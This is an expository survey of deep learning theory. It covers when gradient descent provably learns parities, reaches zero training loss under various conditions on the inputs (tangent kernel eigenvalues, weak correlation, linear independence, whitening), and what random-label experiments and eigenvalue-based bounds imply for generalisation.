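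*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD with small enough batches learns parities in polynomial time from a carefully chosen starting point that doesn't depend on which parity is the target. The network's architecture and starting weights are designed so that training carries out another learning algorithm, which for parities is Gaussian elimination. The same method lets SGD imitate any efficient learner.

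It follows that SGD in general requires nothing of the data except that some efficient algorithm can learn them. The conditions in theorems about neural networks apply to particular networks, starting points and levels of noise. This changes little in practice, because nobody trains the networks used in the construction, and the networks people do train fail on parities of moderate size. The construction also does not help with Daniely and Vardi's targets, which no efficient algorithm can learn if their assumption holds.

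*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, October 2026) gives a different counterexample, with a more natural two-layer ReLU network that learns one class of targets under every input distribution. The input consists of $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits. Each block has an unknown rule that requires certain bits to be 1 and certain others to be 0, and the label is $+1$ if at least one block satisfies its rule. Each hidden unit receives a single block, so the block structure is built into the architecture.

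Training has two stages. In the first, the hidden weights take a single step that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, with random noise in the biases. After this step, some units that respond to a few positive examples count how many bit values of a new input occur in none of those examples. In the second stage, SGD trains only the output weights, which is a convex problem, to combine these counts into an approximation of the rules.

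The required width depends on a cutoff $r$, which sets how far the counters must count. The logarithm of the width grows, up to logarithmic factors, like $m^2/r+\sqrt r$, where the first term comes from finding good groups of examples and the second from approximating the rules. The terms are equal when $r=m^{4/3}$, and training then takes at most $\exp(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon)))$ total computation for an expected error of $\varepsilon$. A linear model on any fixed set of features needs at least $2^{cm}$ features for some constant $c>0$, so a network that learns its features has a provable advantage whatever the inputs are.

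This is not polynomial learnability, because the input has $m^3$ bits and the guaranteed bound on computation grows roughly like $e^{d^{2/9}}$ in the input dimension $d$. If all the unspecified constants were 1 and the error 10%, the bound would fall below $2^m$ only when $m$ exceeded about 300 million. The result is compatible with Shamir's theorem, which excludes only polynomial-time learners that are linearly invariant. Barzilai's network is not linearly invariant, because it reads the blocks separately and its first step treats each coordinate by itself.

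## Conditions on the inputs that guarantee zero training loss

Parities and periodic targets make it hard to reach low error on new examples. Zero training loss is easier to reach, and a wide enough network can do so on almost any set of distinct inputs, even when no learner could predict the labels. Several theorems prove this under different conditions on the inputs, and roughly, milder conditions require wider networks.

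### The tangent kernel matrix

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\max(0,\,w_r\cdot x).$$

The weight vectors $w_r$ start as standard Gaussian vectors, and the output weights $a_r$ are random signs that stay fixed. Each input vector has length 1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The simplest version of the proof uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

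Instead of following the weights, the proof follows the predictions $u_i=f(x_i)$ on the $n$ training examples. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=H(t)\,(y-u),\qquad H_{ij}(t)=x_i\cdot x_j\times\bigl(\text{fraction of units active on both }x_i\text{ and }x_j\bigr).$$

$H$ is the tangent kernel matrix. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the inner product of the gradients of two predictions, so it measures how much a step that corrects the prediction on $x_j$ also moves the prediction on $x_i$. If the least eigenvalue of $H$ never falls below $\lambda/2$, then

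$$\frac{d}{dt}\|y-u\|^2=-2(y-u)^\top H\,(y-u)\le-\lambda\,\|y-u\|^2,$$

and the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The rest of the proof keeps this eigenvalue away from zero:

1. For infinitely many units, the starting matrix is $H^\infty$, with entries $x_i\cdot x_j\,(\pi-\theta_{ij})/(2\pi)$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two inputs. Let $\lambda_0$ be its least eigenvalue. With on the order of $(n^2/\lambda_0^2)\log(n/q)$ units, the least eigenvalue at the start is at least $\frac34\lambda_0$, except with probability $q$.
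2. $H$ changes only when a unit switches on or off for some example. A unit that moves a distance of at most $R$ can switch on $x_i$ only if $|w_r(0)\cdot x_i|<R$, which has probability at most $0.8R$. So if no unit moves farther than about $q\lambda_0/n^2$, the least eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$.
3. While it does, the error shrinks exponentially, which limits how far the weights can travel in total. No unit moves farther than $\sqrt n\,\|y-u(0)\|/(\sqrt m\,\lambda_0)$.
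4. With $m$ on the order of $n^6/(\lambda_0^4q^3)$, this distance is smaller than $q\lambda_0/n^2$. The units therefore never get far enough from their starting points to spoil the eigenvalue, and the loss goes to zero.

Width helps because each unit has to move only about $1/\sqrt m$ as far as a single unit would. An earlier theorem by Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang also relied on units that rarely switch, but the width it required grew with the accuracy demanded, so it did not guarantee that any finite network would reach zero loss. Du and colleagues removed that dependence. They also proved the result for ordinary gradient descent with a step size on the order of $\lambda_0/n^2$, and for gradient flow that trains both layers.

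The data enter only through $\lambda_0$, which is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Let $\phi_i(w)$ equal $x_i$ when $w\cdot x_i\ge0$ and zero otherwise. The entries of $H^\infty$ are the averages of $\phi_i(w)\cdot\phi_j(w)$ over Gaussian $w$, and such a matrix has a positive least eigenvalue exactly when the functions $\phi_i$ are linearly independent. Each $\phi_i$ jumps as $w$ crosses the plane perpendicular to $x_i$. If no other input is parallel to $x_i$, no other function jumps at a typical point of that plane, so the others cannot cancel the jump. Therefore, $\phi_i$ must have coefficient zero in any linear combination of the functions that equals zero. The same holds for every input, so the functions are linearly independent.

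"Parallel" includes opposite inputs because a network without biases cannot always fit their labels. In such a network, $f(x)-f(-x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_r a_r\,w_r\cdot x$, which is linear in $x$. Three pairs of opposite points in a plane can have labels that violate this, and then no width is enough to fit them. The same can happen with inputs $x$ and $2x$, because $f(2x)=2f(x)$.

Biases remove most of these restrictions. A bias acts like an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, so the parallel inputs $x$ and $2x$ become $(x,1)$ and $(2x,1)$, which are not parallel. *Convergence rates for gradient descent* (Jentzen and Kröger, 2021) proves convergence to zero loss for networks with biases when the inputs are distinct, and its main example has inputs with positive coordinates. The proof requires a width on the order of $n^7/\lambda^5$, where $\lambda$ is the least eigenvalue of the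 corresponding matrix.

### Two inputs at a small angle

Positive can still mean tiny. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ of at most 90 degrees, both diagonal entries of $H^\infty$ are $1/2$, and the least eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_0=\frac12-\frac{\cos\theta\,(\pi-\theta)}{2\pi}.$$

With constants and the failure probability left out, the width bound $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ becomes:

| Angle (radians) | $\lambda_0$ | Width bound |
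| --- | --- | --- |
| $\pi/2$ | 0.5 | 1,024 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | $6\times10^8$ |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | $9\times10^{12}$ |

At small angles $\lambda_0$ is about $\theta/(2\pi)$, so halving the angle multiplies the bound by about 16. Two ReLU units can represent any two labels on such a pair, so the trillions of units come from the proof rather than the task.

The weights also barely move in this example. With $\theta=0.1$, labels of $\pm1$ and a width of $6\times10^8$, no weight vector moves farther than about 0.006, while its entries start with a typical size of 1.

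If the two inputs coincide, $\lambda_0$ is zero and the difference between the two predictions never changes, so training cannot fit contradictory labels. At $\theta=0.1$, training corrects equal errors on the two examples at a rate of 0.98 and opposite errors at a rate of 0.018. Opposite labels therefore take about 54 times as long to fit as equal ones, so the speed of training depends on how the labels align with the matrix's eigenvectors.

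CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ training images of dimension $d=3{,}072$. They very plausibly satisfy the condition on the data, since Du and colleagues note that most real datasets contain no two parallel inputs. But $n^6$ is $1.6\times10^{28}$ and $\lambda_0$ can't exceed $1/2$, so the width bound is at least $2.5\times10^{29}$ units even with a constant of 1. A single pair of images at an angle of 0.1 radians would raise it to about $10^{35}$, because the least eigenvalue of the whole matrix is never larger than that of the $2\times2$ matrix for any pair. The step size would have to be below $10^{-9}$.

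For comparison, Du and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Daniel Soudry and Yair Carmon: if $md\ge n$, the training error is zero at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable. For CIFAR-10, 17 units are enough to meet this condition. However, the loss of a ReLU network isn't differentiable everywhere, and the result doesn't guarantee that gradient descent ends at a point where it is.

### Deeper networks and smaller widths

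Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) extended the result to deep ReLU networks in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. They assume that all inputs have length 1 and that every pair satisfies $\|x_i-x_j\|\ge\delta$. The distance between two such inputs at a small angle $\theta$ is close to $\theta$, so for small $\delta$ the condition requires an angle of at least about $\delta$ between them. A width polynomial in $n$, the depth $L$ and $1/\delta$ is then enough for gradient descent or SGD to bring the training loss below any chosen level.

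*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the polynomial as about $n^{30}L^{30}$, leaving aside the dependence on the data. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, $n^{30}$ alone is about $10^{141}$. The paper's own theorem requires about $n^4L^2$ units per layer for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. For ordinary fully connected networks, the factor for depth is exponential in $L$. The $n^4$ factor is about $6\times10^{18}$ for CIFAR-10.

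Part of this improvement comes from replacing ReLU with a smooth activation, which lowers the bound from $n^6$ to $n^4$ even with one hidden layer. With ReLU, the proof adds up the expected changes in all $n^2$ entries of $H$, since any unit might switch on or off. With a smooth activation, units don't switch, so a small movement of the weights changes every entry by a small amount. An $n\times n$ matrix with entries of size at most $s$ has norm at most $ns$, so the weights may move $n$ times farther than in the ReLU proof, and the required width falls by a factor of $n^2$.

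*Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset via gradient descent* (2019) lowers the width bound for one hidden layer further, to the order of $n^2\log n/\lambda_0^2$. For CIFAR-10 that is still more than 2.5 billion units, even before dividing by $\lambda_0^2$, which increases the number. In practice, people use layers with hundreds or thousands of units on CIFAR-10. These papers barely change the theorems' conditions on the data, so the gap between theory and practice is almost entirely in the width.

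### The lazy regime, and why fitting the labels explains little

In all of these proofs the weights barely leave their starting values $w_0$. For such small movements a network is almost linear in its weights:

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

In the lazy regime, the gradient $\nabla_w f(x;w_0)$ acts as a list of features of $x$ that the random start fixes, and training only adjusts their coefficients. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network is the starting function plus a weighted sum of $n$ fixed functions, one per training example, which makes it a kernel method. The hidden units don't turn towards directions that matter for the target, so there is no feature learning.

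The theorems place almost no condition on the labels. Du and colleagues require only that the labels have bounded size, so the guarantee covers even labels chosen by coin flips. They present this as a strength because experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues in 2016 had shown that real networks can also fit random labels. Du and colleagues ran their own experiment on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, with labels drawn from a Gaussian independently of the inputs. As predicted, wider networks fitted these labels faster, fewer of their units switched on or off, and their weights moved less from their initial values.

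Because of this generality, the theorems can't explain learning. *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) points out that a very wide network may have infinitely many weight settings with zero training loss, and not all of them do well on new examples.

For example, suppose we draw 1,000 random inputs with 30 coordinates of $\pm1$ and label them by the parity over an unknown subset of the coordinates. With probability 99.9%, no two of the inputs are equal or opposite, so a wide enough network reaches zero training loss. But the output of the infinitely wide network lies in a space spanned by 1,001 fixed functions. The $2^{30}$ parities are orthonormal, so on average over the subsets this space captures $1001/2^{30}$ of the target's squared norm, or about one part in a million. On new inputs, the network's mean squared error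 can therefore hardly improve on that of a network that always outputs zero.

Having no two inputs parallel is enough to guarantee zero training loss in a very wide network, but it has almost no bearing on learnability. It also probably doesn't explain how practical networks reach zero training loss, since they are far narrower and their features change during training. Other theorems let the weights move freely, but the best-known ones require infinitely many hidden units.

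### Weakly correlated inputs

*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) requires only a few dozen units and allows the weights to move, but it places much stronger conditions on the inputs. The network is $f(x)=\frac1p\sum_j a_j\max(0,w_j\cdot x)$ with $p$ units, and gradient flow trains both layers. The starting weights can have any scale, as long as each unit satisfies $|a_j|\ge\|w_j\|$.

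Let $X$ be the matrix with the inputs as its columns, so that $X^\top X$ lists all their inner products. For inputs of length 1 and labels of $\pm1$, the condition is

$$\|X^\top X-I\|<\frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

where the norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue. (Labels of unequal size make the limit stricter.) For two inputs this means $|\cos\theta|<0.71$, an angle between 45 and 135 degrees, whereas Du and colleagues accept any angle that isn't 0 or 180.

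Under this condition, the training loss goes to zero with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the network has $p\ge4\ln(n/\varepsilon)$ units. For 50,000 examples and a failure probability of 1%, 62 units are enough.

The proof tracks a curvature along the path that training actually takes,

$$\mu(t)=p\,\frac{\|\nabla L(t)\|^2}{L(t)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad L(t)=L(0)\exp\Bigl(-\int_0^t\mu(s)\,ds\Bigr).$$

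The factor $p$ reflects a convention that speeds up the flow. The loss goes to zero if $\mu$ stays above a positive number, and it doesn't matter what the landscape looks like elsewhere. For inputs of length 1,

$$\mu(t)\ge\frac2n\bigl(1-\|X^\top X-I\|\bigr)\,\min_i\;\frac1p\sum_{j\text{ active on }x_i}a_j^2.$$

The bracket is positive because the inputs are weakly correlated. The remaining step is to show that every example always has at least one active unit with a sizeable output weight.

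The output weights are easy to control because gradient flow keeps $a_j^2-\|w_j\|^2$ constant for each unit. If a unit starts with $|a_j|>\|w_j\|$, its output weight never reaches zero or changes sign.

If an example has a positive label and the network's output on it is positive, some unit with a positive output weight must be active on that example. If the output is zero or negative, the error is at least as large as the label. Because the other examples are only weakly correlated with this one, their combined effect on the most active unit with a positive output weight is smaller than the effect of this error. The unit's activation therefore rises, and the unit stays active on the example. The same argument applies to examples with negative labels.

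Each example therefore needs only one suitable unit at the start, meaning one that is active on that example and has an output weight of the right sign. A random unit is suitable for a given example with probability $1/4$. The probability that all $p$ units are unsuitable for that example is $(3/4)^p$, so the probability that at least one of the $n$ examples has no suitable unit is at most $n(3/4)^p$, which is below $\varepsilon$ once $p\ge4\ln(n/\varepsilon)$. When the inputs are exactly orthogonal, a logarithmic number of units is also necessary.

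The guaranteed convergence is slow, with $\mu$ on the order of $1/n$. For orthogonal inputs, Dana and colleagues prove that the eventual rate is between order $1/n$ and order $1/\sqrt n$. They conjecture that it is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is consistent with results from 500 networks trained in 2,000 dimensions.

For $n$ random whitened inputs in $d$ dimensions, scaled to length about 1, the norm of $X^\top X-I$ is roughly $2\sqrt{n/d}$. The condition requires this norm to be below $1/\sqrt n$, which happens only when $d$ exceeds about $4n^2$. This matches the requirement of $d$ on the order of $n^2$ that Dana and colleagues prove. By this estimate, the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are enough to meet the condition for about 27 examples, and meeting it for 50,000 would take about 10 billion dimensions.

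CIFAR-10 also fails the condition for a more basic reason. It has more examples than dimensions, so its inputs are linearly dependent, $X^\top X$ has an eigenvalue of zero, and $\|X^\top X-I\|$ is at least 1. Rescaling or whitening the inputs can't fix this. The theorem with a practical width therefore can't apply to CIFAR-10, and the other theorem, whose condition CIFAR-10 does meet, requires a network too wide to build.

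Experiments suggest that the condition is much stricter than necessary. Dana and colleagues trained networks whose width was proportional to $\log n$ on whitened random data in 100 dimensions, where the calculation above allows about 5 examples. Training nearly always reached zero loss with up to 2,900 examples and almost never with more than 3,100. For a given width, the threshold grew in proportion to $d$. If the same ratio of 30 examples per dimension held for 3,072 dimensions, it would allow about 92,000 examples, more than CIFAR-10 has, but this extrapolation may fail for images because they are far from whitened random vectors.

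For any $n$ up to a constant times $dp$, some setting of the weights fits all the examples, even in cases where training doesn't find one. The threshold therefore doesn't mark the point where a perfect fit stops existing.

### Correlated inputs and narrow networks

Strongly correlated inputs can make training fail through early alignment, which Hartmut Maennel and colleagues first described in 2018. When the weights start very small, the network's output stays close to zero for a while, so the errors are nearly equal to the labels. During this time the units hardly grow but do rotate, and many can end up pointing in the same direction. According to Dana and colleagues, Etienne Boursier and Nicolas Flammarion proved in 2024 that this can prevent the network from ever fitting the data when the examples are highly correlated.

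Three points are enough to see it. Take the inputs $(1,-\frac12)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,\frac12)$ with labels 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1. Two units fit them exactly:

$$\max(0,\;0.9x_1-0.4x_2)+\max(0,\;0.8x_2).$$

Suppose a network starts with tiny weights that satisfy $|a_j|\ge\|w_j\|$. Early in training, each example pulls the units that are active on it and have positive output weights towards itself. Every pair of inputs has an inner product of at least 0.75, so a pull towards one input raises the activation on all three. Before long, every such unit is active on all three. The examples push units with negative output weights away until those units are inactive on all three and have zero gradient.

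On these three points the network is now a linear function of the input. The best linear fit is $1.033x_1$, with errors of about 0.07, $-0.13$ and 0.07, and training ends there. As with the six points of Świrszcz and colleagues, no small change of the weights lowers the loss. Adding units doesn't help either if the starting weights are small enough, because the new units join the others.

But no two of these inputs are parallel, so the theorem of Du and colleagues applies to them (it assumes inputs of length 1 only for convenience). With the larger starting weights and enormous width that the theorem assumes, gradient descent reaches zero loss on the same three points. Whether correlation between inputs is a problem depends on the starting weights and the width, so a condition on the inputs alone can't determine whether training succeeds.

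Dana and colleagues also give an example of failure when the output weights start out too small relative to the hidden weights, so the condition $|a_j|\ge\|w_j\|$ cannot simply be dropped.

Gradient descent can fail on a narrow network even when the inputs are perfectly isotropic. In 2018 Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir studied networks that add up $k$ ReLU units, with standard Gaussian inputs and labels from a network of the same form whose weight vectors are orthonormal, so a perfect fit exists. For every $k$ from 6 to 20 they proved, with computer assistance, that the loss has local minima that are not global in any input dimension of at least $k$. In their experiments gradient descent often ended in one, and more often as $k$ grew. Adding a few units to the trained network made such failures much rarer.

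### Conditions on dimension, whitening and density

If the inputs are linearly independent, width stops mattering. Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, starts from a general criterion. Let $L$ be a loss that is never negative, and suppose that $\|\nabla L\|^2\ge\alpha L$ everywhere within a distance $r$ of the starting point. If

$$4L(w_0)<r^2\alpha,$$

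gradient flow converges to a point with zero loss inside that ball. The reason is short. Along the flow, $\sqrt L$ falls at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2/(2\sqrt L)$, which is at least $\frac{\sqrt\alpha}{2}\|\nabla L\|$, and $\|\nabla L\|$ is the speed at which the weights move. The whole path can therefore be no longer than $2\sqrt{L(w_0)/\alpha}$, which is less than $r$, so the weights never leave the region where the inequality holds. Ordinary gradient descent also converges if the steps are small enough.

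For the mean squared error, $\alpha$ is at least $4/n$ times the least eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix, so the task is again to keep that eigenvalue large. Chatterjee does this by starting with the first-layer weights and all the biases at zero, the other hidden weights positive, and the output weights positive and large. The gradient of $f(x_i)$ with respect to the weights into a first-layer unit is $x_i$ times a number that depends on the later layers. The later weights are positive and the activation is increasing, so no terms cancel and this number stays positive. The least eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is then at least a positive multiple of the least eigenvalue of $X^\top X$, which is positive when the inputs are linearly independent.

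Because the first layer starts at zero, the network initially outputs zero whatever the output weights are. Increasing these weights raises $\alpha$ without changing the initial loss, so the criterion holds once they are large enough. The activations must be smooth and strictly increasing, like tanh, with $\sigma(0)=0$. The network can have any depth and any hidden widths, even one unit per layer.

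Linear independence is a strong assumption. At most $d$ inputs of dimension $d$ can be linearly independent, so at most 3,072 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images could qualify, and linear regression already fits such data perfectly. The theorem shows that gradient descent can also fit them with a deep, non-convex network. Chatterjee says that it gives no guarantee for ordinary deep learning, where examples far outnumber dimensions. In his experiments, training was substantially faster from the special starting point than from standard random ones at the same small width.

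Whitening appears in theorems about deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and compute $W_N\cdots W_1x$. Such a network can represent only linear maps, but its loss is non-convex in the weights. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, assume inputs with $\frac1nXX^\top=I$. The loss then equals

$$\tfrac12\|W_N\cdots W_1-\Phi\|^2$$

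plus a constant, where $\Phi=\frac1nYX^\top$ is the best linear map and $Y$ holds the labels. Gradient descent converges exponentially fast to the lowest loss if no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, and if the starting weights satisfy two conditions. Adjacent layers must be approximately balanced, meaning that $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}\approx W_jW_j^\top$, and the product of the layers must start closer to $\Phi$ than any matrix of lower rank is.

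A network with one input, one output and two weights illustrates the condition on the starting distance. The loss is $\frac12(w_2w_1-1)^2$, so the target $\Phi$ is 1, and the only $1\times1$ matrix of lower rank is 0. If the weights start at $w_1=w_2=\frac12$, their product is $\frac14$, which is closer to 1 than 0 is. The condition holds, and gradient flow converges to the minimum at $w_1=w_2=1$. If they start at $w_1=\frac12$, $w_2=-\frac12$, their product is $-\frac14$, which is farther from 1 than 0 is. The condition fails, and both weights shrink to zero, where the gradient vanishes and the loss is $\frac12$. With one output and small random starting weights, the condition holds about half the time.

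Whitening requires only that the inputs span all $d$ dimensions. This takes at least $d$ examples, whereas Chatterjee's theorem allows at most $d$. CIFAR-10 has enough images, but the lowest loss in this setting is that of linear regression, which is generally not zero for 50,000 images.

Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018) prove in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* that linear networks with one hidden layer converge to a global minimum for almost every training set and almost every starting point, so the data don't need to be whitened. For deeper linear networks, they prove convergence to a stationary point and conjecture that the stronger result also holds.

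Wang's theorem of June 2026 assumes that the inputs come from a joint probability density. This condition also acts through the tangent kernel matrix. With probability one and for almost every starting point, it keeps the matrix's smallest eigenvalue positive at every step of training, even outside the lazy regime, where the weights may move a long way. Strictly, 8-bit images have no density because their pixels take only 256 values, but adding a tiny amount of random noise would give them one.

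Requiring a positive eigenvalue at every step is a weaker condition than requiring one that stays above a fixed positive level. In Wang's bound, each step multiplies the loss by a factor below 1, and the factor is closer to 1 when the eigenvalue is smaller. If successive steps cut the loss by $\frac12$, $\frac14$, $\frac18$ and so on, it would level off at 29% of its initial value. The theorem therefore guarantees only that gradient descent reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, but it requires only one layer to be very wide. Under standard starting weights, the step size it allows depends on the depth and the smaller dimension of each weight matrix, whereas in lazy-regime theorems the step size usually shrinks as the network gets wider.

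In the table below, $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the input dimension, $L$ the number of layers and $\lambda$ the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width tangent kernel matrix. The widths leave out constants, and only the width for weakly correlated inputs includes the failure probability $\varepsilon$.

| Theorem | Assumption on the inputs | Width | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues, one hidden ReLU layer | No two parallel | $n^6/\lambda^4$ | Zero training loss |
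| Jentzen and Kröger, one hidden layer with biases | All distinct | $n^7/\lambda^5$ | Zero training loss |
| Du, Lee and colleagues, deep residual networks | No two parallel | $n^4L^2$, times a factor that depends on the data | Zero training loss |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, deep ReLU networks | Every pair at least $\delta$ apart | Polynomial in $n$, $L$ and $1/\delta$ | Training loss below any chosen level |
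| Dana and colleagues, one hidden ReLU layer | Weakly correlated ($d$ of order $n^2$ if random) | $4\ln(n/\varepsilon)$ | Zero training loss, under gradient flow |
| Chatterjee, deep networks with smooth activations | Linearly independent, so $d\ge n$ | Any | Zero training loss from a special starting point |
| Arora and colleagues, deep linear networks | Whitened | At least the smaller of the input and output dimensions | Lowest loss of any linear map, from a suitable starting point |
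| Wang, transformers and other deep networks | Joint probability density | One layer wider than $nd$ | Neighbourhood of a stationary point |

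## Conditions that tie the labels to the inputs

Like the very wide networks in the theorems, real networks can fit labels that no learner could predict. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on the same photographs, once with the correct labels and once with random ones.

### Fitting random labels

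For the random version, Zhang and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images one of the ten classes at random and kept those labels throughout training. The networks, optimizer and optimizer settings stayed the same. The table shows percent accuracy for training without regularization (extra measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights).

| Network | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
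| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger network than those used on CIFAR-10 fitted 95.2% of the random labels without any retuning. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, against 59.8% after training on the true labels. On CIFAR-10, a penalty on large weights stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, but it did not stop Inception or the fully connected networks. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily with the random share towards 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes.

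Zhang and colleagues report that random labels slowed training by a small constant factor. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay written about ten years later, gives the factor as 1.5 to 3.5. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured how the slowdown depends on the number of images $n$. With a fixed batch size and step size, their convolutional networks needed about $a+b/n$ passes through the data to reach 95% training accuracy. The constant $b$ was about 75,000 for both true and random labels, while $a$ was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. By this formula, 3,125 images take about 34 passes with true labels and 59 with random ones, and 50,000 images take about 12 and 36, so the slowdown grows from 1.7-fold to threefold. The networks also need fewer passes to memorise random labels when there are more of them, and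 nobody has identified the reason.

The runs with true and random labels share the images, the network, the distribution of starting weights and the training method, so any quantity computed from these alone is the same in both. A bound on test error that uses only such quantities must also hold for the random labels, where the error is 90%, so it can't guarantee a lower error for the true labels. This rules out $\lambda_0$, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix, and every other condition on the inputs alone as a full explanation of low test error. It also rules out classical measures of a network's flexibility, such as Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the network can match random $\pm1$ labels and is close to its maximum of 1 for a network that can match any such labels.

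### Did the theory need rethinking?

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random-label experiment rules out one defence of the classical theory, that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the functions a network can represent. If the reachable functions were simple in the classical sense, training error and test error would be close for any labels. Random labels force the test error to 90%, so the training error would also have been near 90%, but it was zero. However, the classical guarantees cover the worst case over all distributions, so a very flexible network may still do well on particular data.

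Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the result never called for a new theory. A Gaussian process, a much older kernel-based method, behaves in the same way: it fits CIFAR-10 with no training error however many labels are wrong, and its error on new images grows with the number of wrong labels. An older kind of bound also tells true labels from random ones. Before seeing the data, give every possible function $h$ a probability $P(h)$. With probability $1-\delta$, all of them satisfy

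$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A function that takes $B$ bits to write down in some fixed code can have $P(h)=2^{-B}$. If a network fits the 50,000 true labels perfectly and can be compressed to 1,000 bytes, its test error is at most 24% with 95% confidence. A network that fits random labels can't be compressed that far, because recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. At that size the bound is 107%, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 100%. For a real network with millions of weights, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error.

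*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* still counts older PAC-Bayes bounds of this family among the approaches that the experiment discredits. The 16.6% figure suggests that this is too sweeping. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more serious objection: the length of a description depends on the code, so a different code can give a simple function a long description and a complicated one a short description. Wilson's bound holds for any code fixed in advance, so it doesn't explain why training on photographs ends at functions with short descriptions in the codes people use. Part of that explanation has to come from how the labels relate to the images.

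Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on each of two versions of the data, one with true labels and one with random labels. The networks trained on true labels largely agreed on unseen images. Those trained on random labels agreed on the training images but made confident, contradictory predictions on unseen ones, so the starting weights determined their predictions on unseen images.

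### Labels along the large eigenvalues

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, found a quantity that depends on the labels and doesn't require training the network. They study the very wide ReLU network of Du and colleagues, but with much smaller starting weights, so that its output starts near zero. The tangent kernel matrix then stays close to its infinite-width value $H$, and the predictions $u_k$ on the training set after $k$ steps nearly follow

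$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\eta H(u_k-y),\qquad u_0=0.$$

If $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of $H$ and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalues, the error along each eigenvector shrinks on its own:

$$\|y-u_k\|^2\approx\sum_i(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2k}(v_i\cdot y)^2.$$

Training therefore fits the parts of the labels along large-eigenvalue directions first. For the two inputs at an angle of 0.1, the eigenvalue is 0.98 for equal labels and 0.018 for opposite ones. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent cuts the error to 1% of its starting value in 467 steps when the labels are equal and in about 25,100 steps (54 times as many) when they are opposite.

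The eigenvalues also control the test error:

1. In the lazy regime, gradient descent makes the shortest of all the weight movements that fit the labels, and its length is $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$.
2. Networks within a distance $B$ of the start have a Rademacher complexity of about $B/\sqrt{2n}$, however wide they are.
3. By a standard theorem, the gap between training and test error is at most about twice the Rademacher complexity.

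The training error is zero, so apart from a smaller term

$$\text{test error}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}.$$

In the two-input example, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is $2/0.98$, or about 2.0, for equal labels and about 109 for opposite ones. The weights must travel a total distance of 1.4 in the first case and 10.4 in the second. (Two examples are too few for the bound itself to be useful.)

The bound correctly gives no guarantee for random labels. For coin-flip labels, the average of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is the sum of the $1/\lambda_i$. For inputs of length 1, the $\lambda_i$ add up to $n/2$, so that sum is at least $2n$. Putting this into the formula gives a bound of at least 2, but an error rate can't exceed 1. The average is also at least $2n$ for parities, because the parity labels of two distinct inputs are uncorrelated when averaged over all subsets of coordinates.

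The condition holds for targets of the form $y_i=\alpha(\beta\cdot x_i)^p$, where $p$ is 1 or any even number. For these targets, $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}\le3p\,|\alpha|\,\|\beta\|^p$ for any number of examples. Sums of such targets also satisfy the condition. For a linear target with $\alpha=\|\beta\|=1$, the main term of the bound falls to 10% at 1,800 examples. Odd powers above 1 are excluded because a ReLU network without biases can represent an odd function only if it is linear.

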